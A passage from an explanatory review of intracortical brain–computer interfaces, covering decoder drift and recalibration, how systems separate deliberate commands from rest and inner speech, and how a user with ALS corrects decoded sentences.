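Some of the drift comes from changes at the electrodes. An array can move slightly in the brain, so that an electrode loses one neuron and picks up another. Hardware faults also change what the electrodes record. *Test-Time Adaptation of Spiking Neural Networks for Intracortical Neural Decoding* (2026) also lists the scar tissue that gradually forms around the implant as a cause.

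Neurons' baseline firing can also shift within minutes, and their preferred directions often change over days. Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings*, point out that people also learn and change their mental strategy, so some drift comes from the user's efforts to control the device. Divided attention may matter less, since *Motor cortex-based intracortical BCI performance is robust to changes in attentional load* found that control held up while people did a second task.

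### Baseline shifts and changes in tuning

The two-channel decoder from earlier shows why engineers treat these as separate problems. Each extra spike per second adds 0.5 cm/s of rightward velocity on the first channel and 0.5 cm/s of upward velocity on the second.

Suppose the first channel's baseline rises by 10 spikes per second, perhaps because its electrode now picks up a second neuron. The decoder still subtracts the old baseline, so it treats the extra spikes as an attempt to move right, and the cursor moves right at 5 cm/s while the user is resting. If she tries as hard as she can to move left, the channel's firing drops by 10 spikes per second and the cursor only stops.

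A baseline shift adds the same error to every command, so software can remove it by measuring the new baseline and subtracting that instead of the old one. In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) asked their participant to relax for 30 seconds at the start of each session, then adjusted the decoder so that the cursor stayed still on average.

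The choice of reference period can greatly affect how well a decoder detects movement. *Real-Time Decoding of Movement Onset and Offset for Brain-Controlled Rehabilitation Exoskeleton* (2026) compared two baselines on stored EEG, one from the task itself and one from periods when the user looked at a fixed point. The score for detecting the start of a movement was 0.554 with the task baseline and 0.866 with the fixation baseline, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

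A change in tuning is harder to fix. Suppose the first channel's preferred direction turns 30 degrees, from right towards up. When the user pushes straight up, this channel now fires 5 spikes per second above baseline, and the cursor veers right at 2.5 cm/s while rising at 5 cm/s. When she pushes down, it veers left. No constant correction fixes both errors, and recording at rest can't detect the change because both channels are at their usual baselines. The decoder needs new weights, which in this case set horizontal velocity to 0.58 times the first channel's change in firing from baseline minus 0.29 times the second's.

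Refitting can't recover a signal that the electrodes no longer pick up. In *The influence of non-stationarity of spike signals on decoding performance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) simulated 96 neurons and changed one property at a time over 11 sessions. When the neurons' preferred directions changed by up to 46 degrees, a decoder refitted in every session stayed accurate. When firing rates fell from 28 spikes per second to about 1, or the number of neurons fell to 26, even refitted decoders eventually became much less accurate.

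### Five years of one man's recordings

Wilson and colleagues measured both kinds of drift in 73 sessions of cursor control between 2016 and 2021. The participant, known as T5, is a man with a spinal cord injury in the BrainGate trial. They fitted a linear decoder to one set of data and tested it on another, from the same session or a later one:

| Measure | Within a session | After one to two weeks |
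|---|---|---|
| Decoder bias (1 = as large as a full push) | 0.24 on average | 0.79 (median) |
| Angle between old and new decoder weights (median) | 41 degrees | 71 degrees |
| Fit, R² (1 = perfect prediction; median) | 0.39 | 0.21 |

The shifted baseline in the two-channel example has a bias of exactly 1. At a bias of 0.79, the cursor moves at about a fifth of its normal speed when the user pushes against the bias, and at almost twice its normal speed when the user pushes with it. Wilson and colleagues consider this almost impossible to control.

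T5 had 192 channels, and when the tuning of many channels changes at random, the effects on the cursor's direction mostly cancel out, so the cursor doesn't veer off by the full 71 degrees. The main result is a weaker signal with the same amount of noise. In the team's simplified model, the old decoder picks up a share of the signal equal to the cosine of the angle, or about a third at 71 degrees. Some of the 41 degrees within a session probably comes from noise in fitting the decoders, since each was fit on only part of a session's data.

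The fit fell by almost half even after the researchers corrected the baselines, so changes in tuning must account for much of the loss.

T5's signals may be unusually unstable. Wilson and colleagues cite monkey recordings in which fixed decoders stayed accurate for hundreds of days, but they also cite other human participants whose signals drifted quickly. Electrodes on the surface of the cortex seem steadier. *Flexible regulation of representations on a drifting manifold* reports more than seven months of robotic-arm control without recalibration. The activity patterns for different imagined movements drifted from day to day, but the distances between them stayed the same, which made the drift easier to allow for.

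### Detecting drift without knowing the intent

In free use, software can't measure a decoder's errors because it doesn't know where the user wants to go. Pun and colleagues therefore developed MINDFUL, a score that uses only the recorded activity and the decoder's output:

1. From the first session or two, the software keeps the activity from moments when the cursor was heading within 4 degrees of a known target. This is the reference.
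2. It takes the latest 60 seconds of activity and calculates how far their distribution differs from the reference. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart.
3. It repeats the calculation every second.

The team tested the score on recordings of T5 and another BrainGate participant, T11, who both used fixed decoders to reach known targets. T11's 15 sessions spanned 142 days. For the first three months, the cursor's direction was off by an average of 27 degrees. After that, the angular error averaged 88 degrees, close to the 90 degrees expected from a cursor moving at random. T5's six sessions spanned 28 days. The version of the score that included the decoder's output correlated with the angular error at 0.93 for T11 and 0.72 for T5.

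These correlations are high for a score computed without the target, but a change in neural activity isn't the same as a change in its relation to intent. If the two channels in the example swapped preferred directions, pushing right would move the cursor up. Yet a minute of pushes in all directions would produce the same mix of firing patterns as before, so the score would stay at zero. A false alarm is more likely in daily life, because someone who spends a minute moving the cursor down a page produces an unusual mix of patterns even if the decoder is fine. Pun and colleagues found that windows shorter than 60 seconds gave weaker correlations, and they warn that movements in personal use may be less evenly spread than in their tasks.

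The score based on neural activity alone also differed in scale between the two men, reaching about 2.75 for T11 and 0.9 for T5. Designers therefore can't simply copy a warning threshold from one user to another.

Pun and colleagues suggest using the score to trigger recalibration, but nobody seems to have reported a live test of this in the two years since. Research on how to recalibrate has progressed further. T5's recordings, for example, seem to come from the one-month experiment in which Wilson and colleagues tested a new recalibration method.

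### Instructed sessions

The standard remedy is to repeat the original fitting. The user stops what they are doing to follow targets or copy sentences, and the software refits the decoder to the new data. The labels are relatively trustworthy, but the user can't use the device in the meantime and often needs a technician's help.

*EDAPT* (Haxel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) starts with a decoder trained on many people and keeps refitting it to the current user. This outperformed fixed decoders across nine datasets. Each update takes less than 200 milliseconds, but it still relies on correct labels, which a user writing an email doesn't supply.

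One compromise is to ask the user afterwards. The man with ALS in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* has a speech decoder that recalibrates continuously in the background. According to *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), his system learned from sentences he had confirmed as correct using eye tracking. These labels are better than guesses if he checks carefully, but if he accepts a nearly correct sentence to save effort, the decoder trains on the wrong word.

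### Matching new signals to old ones

Distribution matching needs no labels. It leaves the decoder alone and transforms the new signals to resemble those from the day when the decoder worked. Wilson and colleagues tested a version called factor analysis stabilisation:

1. On the first day, the software finds a few patterns of activity, shared across channels, that explain much of the variation. The researchers fit a decoder to these patterns.
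2. On a later day, it finds the patterns again.
3. It picks out the channels whose part in the patterns has changed least, and uses them to calculate the rotation that best lines up the new patterns with the old.
4. It applies this rotation to the new activity and passes the result to the old decoder.

A newer approach trains two neural networks against each other. One transforms the new signals to resemble the old ones, while the other is trained to distinguish the two. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* (Ma, Rizzoglio and colleagues, 2023) compared three methods on recordings from six monkeys, spanning roughly 30 to 100 days. One day after the original fitting, R² was 0.02 lower with the best network than with a decoder refitted that day, and 0.11 lower with a factor analysis method. These losses grew for all three methods as more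 time passed since the original fitting.

Like MINDFUL, matching cannot detect a swap of the two channels, because the swap leaves no difference for it to correct. Wilson and colleagues suspect that a related problem caused the failures they saw in T5's data. Pushes in all directions can produce a roughly circular cloud of activity, which looks much the same after any rotation. The software then depends on a few stable channels to find the right rotation, and fewer channels remain stable over time.

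### Inferring where the user was going

A third approach derives labels from the way people use a cursor. Retrospective target inference, described earlier, labels the movements before each selection on the assumption that the user was aiming at the selected target. It provides no labels for periods without selections, such as when someone is reading or moving through a menu.

Wilson and colleagues' method, PRI-T, uses the whole path of the cursor. It relies on a hidden Markov model, which describes something unseen that changes over time and leaves visible traces. Here the unseen thing is the user's target, and the traces are the cursor's positions and velocities. The model makes these assumptions:

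- The target is in one of 400 squares on the screen, all equally likely at the start.
- Every 20 milliseconds, the target stays where it is with probability 0.999. Otherwise it jumps to another square, with no preference for any of them.
- The cursor tends to move towards the target, and small errors in direction are more likely than large ones. Near the target the model allows larger errors, because a small shift in position there changes the angle a lot.

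With a 0.999 probability of staying the same at each step, a target lasts 20 seconds on average, much longer than people usually take to reach one. The model's estimate of the target therefore switches only after consistent evidence, and brief wobbles have little effect.

After a few minutes of use, the software finds the sequence of targets that best explains the entire path, so later movements can change which targets it infers for earlier ones. It also calculates the probability of the inferred target at each moment and squares it to get a weight, so a moment with a probability of 90% counts nine times as much as one with 30%. Then it refits the decoder as if the user had been trying to move towards the inferred targets throughout.

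The weighting improved results on T5's recordings but made them worse on recordings of T11's personal computer use, which included writing emails, browsing and reading e-books. This mixed result is a reason to be careful with the weighting, since the confidence comes from the same model as the guess. Decoders fitted to targets inferred from T11's computer use worked fairly well on separate tests with known targets, though they never performed quite as well as decoders fitted to known targets. PRI-T generally needed less data than inferring targets by looking back from selections. All of these results came from offline analyses.

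#### Sixty simulated days

PRI-T had no clear advantage over distribution matching on pairs of recorded sessions. When the old decoder still worked tolerably after baseline correction, both methods performed about 90% as well as refitting with known targets. Both failed once the tuning had rotated by roughly 90 degrees.

Wilson and colleagues then tried taking smaller steps. They simulated a user whose tuning turned by about 24 degrees a day, a rate based on T5's recordings. Some simulated decoders recalibrated straight from the first day's version, while others recalibrated every day from the previous day's version. These were the average times to reach a target on day 60, when the limit was ten seconds:

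| Method | Straight from day 0 | Daily, from the day before |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting cursor speed only | 9.6 s | – |
| Distribution matching | 8.6 s | About 3 s |
| Looking back from selections | 8.4 s | 1.8 s |
| PRI-T | 7.9 s | 1.5 s |
| Instructed sessions | – | 1.5 s |

Recalibrating daily mattered far more than the choice of method. However, some sessions were still uncontrollable with daily matching, while control with PRI-T was as good as in instructed sessions, even though PRI-T was not given any targets.

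The simulation favours target inference because the simulated user always pushes straight towards the target, as the labels assume. The team also made the drift steadier than real drift, to represent future implants with more channels.

#### Why steering reveals the target

In the simulation, errors accumulated only with matching, although daily recalibration builds each decoder on the last one whatever the method. Wilson and colleagues let matching run until the decoder was at least 70 degrees off, then continued for five days with different methods. Continuing with matching at best kept the error from growing, while target inference reduced it.

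The difference comes from the user, who can see the cursor. In the example of the two-channel decoder, the first channel has turned by 30 degrees. The target is at the top of the screen, so the user pushes straight up, but the cursor veers right. She then pushes up and to the left, adjusting until she reaches the target. Because the path ends at the true target, the model can label the whole movement as aimed there. The refit then corrects the weights by pairing her neural activity with the directions in which she was really pushing.

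A stored recording contains no such adjustments to the new error. If the software runs it through the faulty decoder, the calculated velocity points too far right throughout, and the software may guess that the target is on the right. The same method can therefore fail on recordings but work live. Distribution matching gains nothing from the user's steering because it doesn't use the cursor's direction.

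Inferring a user's earlier intent from their selections requires that the user can still reach targets. When the simulated signal was weak, this method failed because the user made too few selections. PRI-T kept working with weaker signals because it could also learn from movements that never ended in a selection.

#### One month with T5

In the live test, targets appeared one at a time at random places. T5 had ten seconds to move the cursor to each one and hold it there for half a second. He alternated between a fixed decoder with baseline correction, a decoder with distribution matching, and a decoder that PRI-T refitted after each four-minute block.

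PRI-T gave the best control throughout the 28 days, and its lead was largest when T5's tuning had changed most. The fixed decoder took an average of 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 but 3.6 seconds on day 28. T5's neural activity had apparently partly returned to its original state, which never happened in the simulated drift.

The comparison wasn't quite fair because matching always started from day 0, while PRI-T built on the previous session. The simulation had already shown that every method performs badly when it corrects for drift in one large step. It is still unknown whether PRI-T would outperform daily matching in a person. PRI-T also required some instruction, because T5 had to do the 30-second rest each day.

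### When a decoder learns from its own guesses

An inferred target is a pseudo-label, and a decoder that refits itself to pseudo-labels can learn to repeat its own mistakes. The best evidence on this comes from text decoding, where a language model can correct the decoder's guesses before the decoder refits to them.

In *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Fan, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), T5 copied sentences by attempting to handwrite them, in roughly monthly sessions over 403 days. After each sentence, a language model corrected the decoder's output, and the software retrained the decoder on the corrected text and older data. Each update took about nine seconds. T5's average word error rate was 6.2%, compared with 26.5% with the original decoder left unchanged.

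They then used the recordings to test how much the quality of the labels mattered:

- With the true sentences as labels, 2.1% of words were wrong, compared with 3.7% with the language model's corrected guesses. Distribution matching left the rate at 23.0%, hardly better than no recalibration.
- When the decoder learned from its own output without a language model, 19.2% of characters were wrong instead of 4.8%.
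- When the team put random spelling errors into the true sentences, the refitted decoder's errors rose almost in proportion.
- Fitting the pseudo-labels more closely reduced errors at first, then increased them as the decoder began to learn the labels' mistakes.

Fan and colleagues don't expect label quality to be a major concern in practice. They argue that future implants will be more accurate and that people will use them often, which leaves little time for drift between updates.

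This is a good answer for random errors, which partly average out over many sentences, but language models also make consistent errors. For the man who wanted kefir, the neural signal favoured the right word by 4 to 1, and the language model at full weight changed it to "coffee". If the software then refits the decoder with "coffee" as the label, the neural signal might favour "kefir" by only 2 to 1 the next time. He would then get "coffee" even with the language model's weight at 0.4, because at that weight the language model favours "coffee" by 3.3 to 1. The decoder would have absorbed some of the language model's prior, and lowering the language model's weight would no longer remove it.

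No experiment described here has shown this happening, though *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) lists cascading errors from language priors among the risks of adaptation in speech systems. T5's experiment was unlikely to reveal the effect, because he copied sentences from a standard collection of English texts and the team scored all words together. Mixing in older data with true labels should also slow the effect. In a better test, people would write their own unusual words and names for several months, and researchers would track errors on those words separately.

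The user might not notice such a change. Fan and colleagues point out that in everyday use the updates could run in the background without the user knowing, which makes it harder to ask for approval.

#### When a copilot moved the cursor

A copilot could cause a similar problem for movement, because the path no longer shows only the user's steering. If the woman's robot arm heads for the phone while she pushes towards the glass, software that infers her target from the path would identify the phone and refit the decoder to match. The decoder's output for her next push towards the glass would then be tilted towards the phone, which would lead the copilot to assign a higher probability to the phone as her target.

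Her corrections normally protect against this. But when the machine has more than half of the control, she may be unable to steer the arm away, and then her real target can't be inferred from the path.

Computer assistance during decoder fitting becomes a problem when software infers the user's target from a cursor path that it partly produced. This is an argument, and no study cited here tests it directly. Assistance isn't harmful in itself. In *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* (2025), a computer sometimes helped move the cursor while the researchers collected training data, but they had set the targets themselves, so the help could not change where they thought the participant was aiming.

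Designers could reduce the risk by inferring targets from the decoder's output before the copilot adds its contribution. This should work as long as the woman keeps trying to move the arm towards the glass. If she gives up and lets the arm take the phone, the software should exclude that attempt from the refit.

### When user and decoder both adapt

People can learn to control even a fixed decoder, but if the decoder changes while they are learning, some of what they have learned stops being useful. A user who has learned to aim slightly left of every target, because the cursor drifts right, will miss to the left once recalibration removes the drift. *From Neurons to Conversation* warns that rapid updates can destabilise a strategy the user has learned. It cites modelling work that argues that the best decoder is one people can learn to control stably and with little effort, even if another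 is more accurate offline.

Users may also respond to errors in ways that mislead the software. Pun and colleagues suggest that a participant who notices a constant pull might push against it, stop trying for a moment, or push with it in the hope of triggering the automatic correction. The last response is sensible, but a labelling rule that assumes people always push towards the target would mislabel it.

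Some systems learn only from whether an action was right, without guessing the target. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Fast Self-Recalibrating Decoder for Intracortical Brain–Machine Interface*, tested this on recordings of two monkeys choosing among three actions. Accuracy was about 20% higher than without retraining. The researchers knew the correct answers, but a live system would need another source of feedback. One candidate is the error-related potential, a brain response to perceiving a mistake. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes an EEG experiment with ten people in which updates guided by this response improved accuracy by about 20% over six hours.

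Engineers have had little theory for deciding how fast a decoder should adapt. UW ECE, the University of Washington's electrical and computer engineering department, quotes its professor Amy Orsborn as saying that the design of such systems "was always ad hoc". In 2026 her team, with Madduri as first author, published a framework that treats the user and the decoder as two players in a game, each trying to reduce its own combination of task error and effort. The team tested the ideas on people who controlled a cursor with muscle signals. *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, a thesis on this work, reports that the framework predicted the outcomes of these interactions and that the interface's settings influenced what users did.

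Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, praises the experiment but doubts that it can show how the users adapted. The team estimated each user's strategy by relating muscle activity to the positions of the cursor and target, but the changing decoder affects which positions occur. If the target is only to the left or right of the cursor during one stretch of data, two users who would react differently to a target above it look identical. Waggoner proves that different strategies can lead to the same estimates.

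This matters less in tasks with movements in many directions, which leave less room for confusion. Waggoner suggests addressing it by adding small random changes to the decoder and seeing how the user responds. Without a test like this, it's hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from the user and how much from the decoder. For example, the faster BrainGate typist sped up while the team was refitting his decoder every day, so we can't tell from his speeds alone how much of the gain came from his own learning.

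## How systems tell deliberate commands from other brain activity

For much of the day, a user isn't aiming at anything, although recalibration methods such as PRI-T treat them as if they always were. The electrodes keep recording while the user rests, watches television, listens to a visitor or thinks about lunch. A decoder built only to turn neural activity into velocities or words will convert this activity too. In the UCLA cursor system, even keeping still was a command that moved the cursor down.

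The simplest way to tell commands from other brain activity is to fix in advance when the user can give them. In synchronous control, the system announces an interval and decodes only the activity within it. In asynchronous control, the user can give a command at any time. Padfield, Camilleri and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control*, found asynchronous control in 54 of 66 studies. They explain that announced intervals would make a wheelchair or an exoskeleton repeatedly stop and start. An asynchronous system needs a detector that determines many times a second whether to act.

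### Votes and thresholds

Candrea, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface*, give unusually complete figures for one such detector. Their participant, a man with ALS, had electrodes on the surface of his cortex and clicked by trying to close his right hand. A speller highlighted rows and then keys in turn, and he clicked when it reached the one he wanted. The detector worked as follows:

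1. Every 100 milliseconds, a neural network used the last second of activity to choose between "rest" and "grasp".
2. The software kept the latest seven choices as votes.
3. It clicked when enough of them were "grasp".
4. It then ignored further votes for one second, so that one attempt could not click twice.

The team tried two thresholds. These are medians across sessions:

| Votes needed | Attempts detected | False clicks per hour | Delay from movement to click |
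|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | 94.9% | 1.74 | 0.93 s |
| 4 of 7 | 97.8% | 6.03 | 0.68 s |

The participant preferred a more sensitive detector even if it made more false clicks, so the team lowered the number of votes needed to register a click from seven to four. His typing speed rose from 9.1 to 10.2 correct characters a minute. Each setting was used in at most nine sessions, so the difference in false clicks could be due to chance.

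Voting helps less than it seems to, because neighbouring choices share nine-tenths of their input, so whatever causes an error in one tends to cause an error in the next. The same problem affected the exoskeleton that waited for five windows in a row.

### From an hourly rate to a day

At 6.03 false clicks an hour, a detector left on for 16 waking hours would make about 96 false clicks a day. The stricter setting would make about 28. Both estimates are probably too low, because a median understates the effect of bad sessions. The team's 95% confidence interval for the mean at four votes corresponds to 86 to 288 false clicks a day.

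False clicks matter more when the user rarely wants to click. While spelling with a click detector, one man made about 115 correct clicks for every false one, which is a minor nuisance. If he used the same detector all day as a call button and needed help ten times, roughly nine in ten calls would be false. Designers may accept false calls to avoid missing a real one, but carers who keep answering false calls may start to ignore calls.

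The daily figures are also accurate only if the false-click rate stays the same when the participant isn't spelling. Candrea and colleagues counted false clicks only while he used the speller in the laboratory. Eating, talking or sleeping could raise or lower the rate.

Other studies test for false clicks with "no-go" trials, in which the participant should do nothing. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025) mixed 10 of these with 40 "go" trials in each run of a reaction-time test, which gave 100 no-go trials for each hand movement. That many trials can reveal a bad detector, but even if a detector made no false clicks in all 100, its true rate could still be 3% per trial. If each trial lasted three seconds, that would be 36 false clicks an hour.

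Recalibration can make false clicks more common. When Candrea and colleagues simulated detectors refitted to the man's earlier spelling sessions, the share of attempts detected rose from 97.3% to 99.1%, but false clicks rose from 9 an hour to 38.

### Active, but not giving a command

A detector that only separates rest from activity also lets through activity that isn't a command. For example, a wheelchair might turn left or right when its user imagines moving the left or right hand. If the user imagines kicking a ball instead, the detector correctly detects activity, and the decoder must then classify the kick as "left" or "right". To prevent this, *Temporal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Asynchronous Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) adds a second stage that rejects activity unlike any of the known commands. This is the same idea as adding "something else" to a copilot's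 list of goals.

Listening can also trigger a speech decoder. Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t put words in my mouth*, recorded from the surface of the sensorimotor cortex in five people undergoing epilepsy treatment. The participants said the syllables of the musical scale ("do, re, mi" and so on), and in a separate task watched and heard a woman say them. The team trained a decoder on each participant's own speech and on rest, then ran it on the listening data, where the right answer was always "rest". Even decoders that detected a participant's own speech very reliably could report syllables when that participant was only listening. A classifier trained on speaking, listening and rest distinguished the three with high accuracy, so including listening in the training data looks like a sensible precaution.

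Some speech BCIs are less likely than others to respond to brain activity that isn't a deliberate command. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, describes an intracortical system that turned attempted speech into a voice and stayed quiet during coughing and nearby conversation.

Home use includes states, such as sleep, that laboratory sessions rarely cover. The man in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, known as T15, has used his system for up to 19 hours at a stretch. He turns on the cursor and click decoders by looking at a button, but the speech decoder runs all the time. According to *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, the speech decoder occasionally produced nonsense when he was nominally asleep.

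### Thinking in words

Inner speech, or silently talking to oneself, is harder to screen out than rest because it uses the same words as speaking. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues studied it in four BrainGate participants with intracortical arrays (*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, 2025). T12, T15 and T17 have ALS, and T16 had a brainstem stroke. T17 could move only his eyes. The other three could still make sounds, but strangers could not understand them.

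The team first asked the participants to attempt, imagine, hear and silently read seven short words. In the parts of the motor cortex most responsive to speech, each word mostly produced a similar pattern across the four tasks, but the pattern was weaker when the participants didn't try to speak. A simple classifier identified 97.9% of participant T12's attempted words and 72.6% of her imagined ones, compared with 14.3% expected by chance.

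Three participants then used inner speech to control a BCI in real time by silently saying sentences shown on a screen. With a 50-word vocabulary, the system got 14%, 24% and 33% of words wrong. T15 and T16 also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, and the error rate ranged from 26% to 54% over three sessions of 15 to 29 sentences each. All three participants preferred inner speech to attempted speech because it took less effort and looked more natural to others.

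In these tests, participants wanted the system to decode their inner speech. But when the researchers ran the inner-speech recordings through decoders trained only on attempted speech, the output still matched the sentences better than chance. A speech BCI can therefore pick up inner speech even if it wasn't designed to.

#### Inner speech that nobody asked for

Kunz and colleagues looked for inner speech in tasks where they hadn't told participants to use it. T12 memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in that order. A decoder could identify the direction at each position better than chance from her neural activity before she moved. It could not do so when she memorised a single arrow, or a drawing of three lines, which is easier to remember as a picture. Telling her to remember the arrows in words made them easier to decode than telling her to picture them.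 The effect was weaker in T16.

T15 and T16 also counted shapes of one kind and colour in a grid of 100. A decoder restricted to the numbers from one to twenty produced higher numbers as the count went on, but that restriction is a very strong prior. With the ordinary language model, the decoder produced an average of only 0.45 number words per trial for T15 and 2.0 for T16, although each grid held at least ten shapes to count.

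In the last task, T15 and T16 answered prompts such as "think about your favorite quote from a movie" in their heads. A decoder trained on inner speech produced an average of 22.3 words for T15 and 9.3 for T16, mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. When the prompt was to clear their minds, it still produced an average of 5.8 and 4.6 words. Perhaps they didn't manage to clear their minds, but a user would want no output either way.

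These systems can detect traces of private inner speech, especially when someone is counting or rehearsing words, but Kunz and colleagues could not decode complete, intelligible sentences when people were thinking freely.

*Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* (2026), a reply to Sankaran and Chiong's *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* (2026), summarises their argument that decoding the motor signals for speech poses a fairly modest risk of surveillance because these signals accompany deliberate attempts to speak. According to the same summary, decoding meaning poses a greater risk because the brain represents meaning whether or not a person wants to communicate. Kunz's results weaken the first claim, since the motor cortex also represents words that people only think, read or hear. The claim still holds as a matter of degree, because those signals are weaker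 and attempts to speak have another distinguishing feature.

### Training a decoder to ignore inner speech

To find how neural activity differs between attempted and imagined speech, Kunz and colleagues mixed attempted and imagined words at random. They averaged the activity over all seven words for each condition and subtracted one average from the other. They call the resulting direction in the neural data the "motor-intent" dimension. Between attempted and imagined speech, activity shifted along this dimension by roughly as much as it differed between words, or more. The shift appeared even in participant T17, whose attempts to speak produce no movement.

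The researchers then trained decoders on attempted sentences labelled with their sounds and imagined sentences labelled as silence. Nobody had yet tried these decoders live, but on stored recordings they decoded attempted speech about as well as before and almost always output nothing during inner speech.

Filtering out inner speech is probably the better protection for people who can use attempted speech, since it works continuously and requires no action from the user. But the test used sentences that participants silently said on instruction, and spontaneous thoughts may produce different neural activity. The method also can't help someone who controls their BCI with inner speech, because it would block their commands.

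Baseline drift could also make the motor-intent shift less reliable. Both are changes in average firing, which is why the team had to mix the two conditions within the same block. If baselines drift toward the activity seen during attempted speech, the software may mistake thinking for trying to speak. Correcting the baseline could also cause errors if a user spends ten minutes only thinking, because the software may treat that activity as the new baseline and subtract part of the difference it needs. No study cited here tests either possibility.

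Users' attempted speech may also come to resemble inner speech more closely if they keep looking for easier ways to produce it. At home, T15 switched from voicing his words to silently mouthing them because it was less tiring.

### An imagined password

Kunz and colleagues tested a password for BCIs controlled by inner speech. The system showed nothing unless it detected the silent phrase "chittychittybangbang", which they chose because people rarely say it otherwise. Participant T12 silently said 40 sentences twice, once with the password first and once without it. The system responded correctly in 79 of 80 trials (98.75%). Password detection was far more accurate than the decoding that followed, which got 43% of the words wrong even with a 50-word vocabulary.

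The test was easier than daily life in that half the trials contained the password, and the team built the language model to treat the password as equally likely to be present or absent. Someone who thinks in words might silently say hundreds of sentences for every time they want to unlock the system. Even if all 40 sentences without the password left the system locked, the true rate of false unlocking could be as high as 7%. The rate is probably much lower because the phrase is so odd, but 40 sentences are too few to confirm that.

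A more basic limit is that a password unlocks the system for a period of use but doesn't identify which thoughts in that period the user wants to output. Suppose a woman unlocks her BCI to answer her doctor. While working out what to say, she thinks "he isn't listening", and then silently says "the pain is worse at night". Both are inner speech, and she didn't try to say either aloud, so the motor-intent shift can't separate them and the system could output both.

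She could repeat the password before every sentence, but that would be tedious in a conversation. If she doesn't, the system needs a way to lock again, which the experiment didn't test because each trial ended after one sentence. An earlier version of T15's system ended an utterance after six seconds without detected speech, or sooner if he pressed a button with his eyes. A six-second pause suits attempted speech, but someone who thinks in words may go a long time without one. An eye-controlled button would work better for as long as the user can move their eyes reliably.

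### Inner speech decoding in 2026

Neuralink has since turned a patient's imagined speech into audible words in the patient's pre-illness voice, according to Myle's *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* (2026). Peer-reviewed data are pending, so Kunz's 26% to 54% remains the most useful published range for a large vocabulary.

Inner speech is much harder to decode from outside the skull. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* describes a 2026 audit by Tates and colleagues, who rebuilt published EEG decoders and ran them on several datasets. On average, decoding was significantly better than chance for only 36.1% of the people in a dataset, and accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported. *Inner-Speech Decoding from EEG Across Three Corpora Under a Fixed Architecture* (November 2026) reports that nobody had previously published a test of one deep-learning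 decoder on more than one inner-speech dataset. For now, an EEG headset is more likely to mistake unrelated activity for a command than to reveal what its wearer is silently saying.

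## How users review, correct and confirm decoded output

A decoder that responds only to deliberate attempts to speak will still get some words wrong, and the user has to notice and fix them. The best record of how this works at home comes from T15, the man with ALS who has a speech and cursor implant. He has since let the researchers publish his name, Casey Harrell. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface* (2026), Harrell and Card write that in the morning his wife connects the equipment, he does about five minutes of calibration exercises, and then he can talk.

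*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports that T15 used the system at home for about 3,800 hours over nearly two years and produced 183,060 sentences, averaging 11 words each. He rated 53.3% of them correct as decoded, 12.9% correct after he edited them, and 26.1% mostly correct, which leaves about 8% incorrect.

These figures are lower than the 99% accuracy in news reports about T15 partly because the 99% is the share of words decoded correctly, in tasks where he copied sentences from a screen. When he mouthed the words silently, as he came to prefer, the decoder got 96.5% of them right in the copying task. If errors were independent, about 68% of 11-word sentences would then be completely right. Fatigue, difficult topics and a software fault could all have contributed to the remaining gap.

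### From a wrong sentence to a right one

Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface*, describe how the team designed the correction screens with T15 over 22 months. He now works through a sentence like this:

1. He tries to speak, and words appear on the screen as he goes.
2. He looks at a "Done" button or waits six seconds. The software then decodes the whole sentence again with larger language models, which typically takes just under two seconds. The final version can differ from the words he has just read.
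3. He rates the sentence as correct, one word wrong, mostly correct or incorrect, or he chooses to correct it.
4. The correction screen offers other likely sentences. If one of them is right, he picks it.
5. Otherwise he selects a wrong word and replaces it from a list of suggestions. He can also insert or delete words, ask for new suggestions, or type a word on an on-screen keyboard.
6. He rates the result. He can then have the computer read it out in a copy of his old voice or type it into another program.

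He does this with an eye tracker, selecting a button by looking at it for half a second to a second.

A language model chooses the suggested words to suit the context, so the suggestions may also omit an unusual word that the decoder missed. When T15 typed words by hand, 76% of the sentences were fully correct in the end, compared with 65% when he used the other editing options. He says in answers published with *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* that most of his completely wrong sentences come from "my obsession about trying to get the exact right word". He also finds that the decoder does worse on sentences of three words or fewer, which give it little context.

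The correction screen went through three versions. The last column here divides the average time by the success rate:

| Version | Time per attempt | Fully correct afterwards | Time per fully corrected sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences only | 19 s | 40% | 48 s |
| Sentences and words on separate screens | 34 s | 41% | 83 s |
| Both on one screen, with more editing options | 62 s | 59% | 105 s |

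Peracha and colleagues take this as a sign that T15 found the extra time worthwhile. He now spends more than twice as long for each sentence he gets fully right, perhaps because he can attempt sentences he would previously have abandoned. The decoder also changed over the same period, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the screens.

T15 estimates that when he tries to correct a sentence, he gets it completely right about 30 to 40% of the time, which is lower than the latest figure in the logs. He said this while talking about sentences with several mistakes, which may explain the difference.

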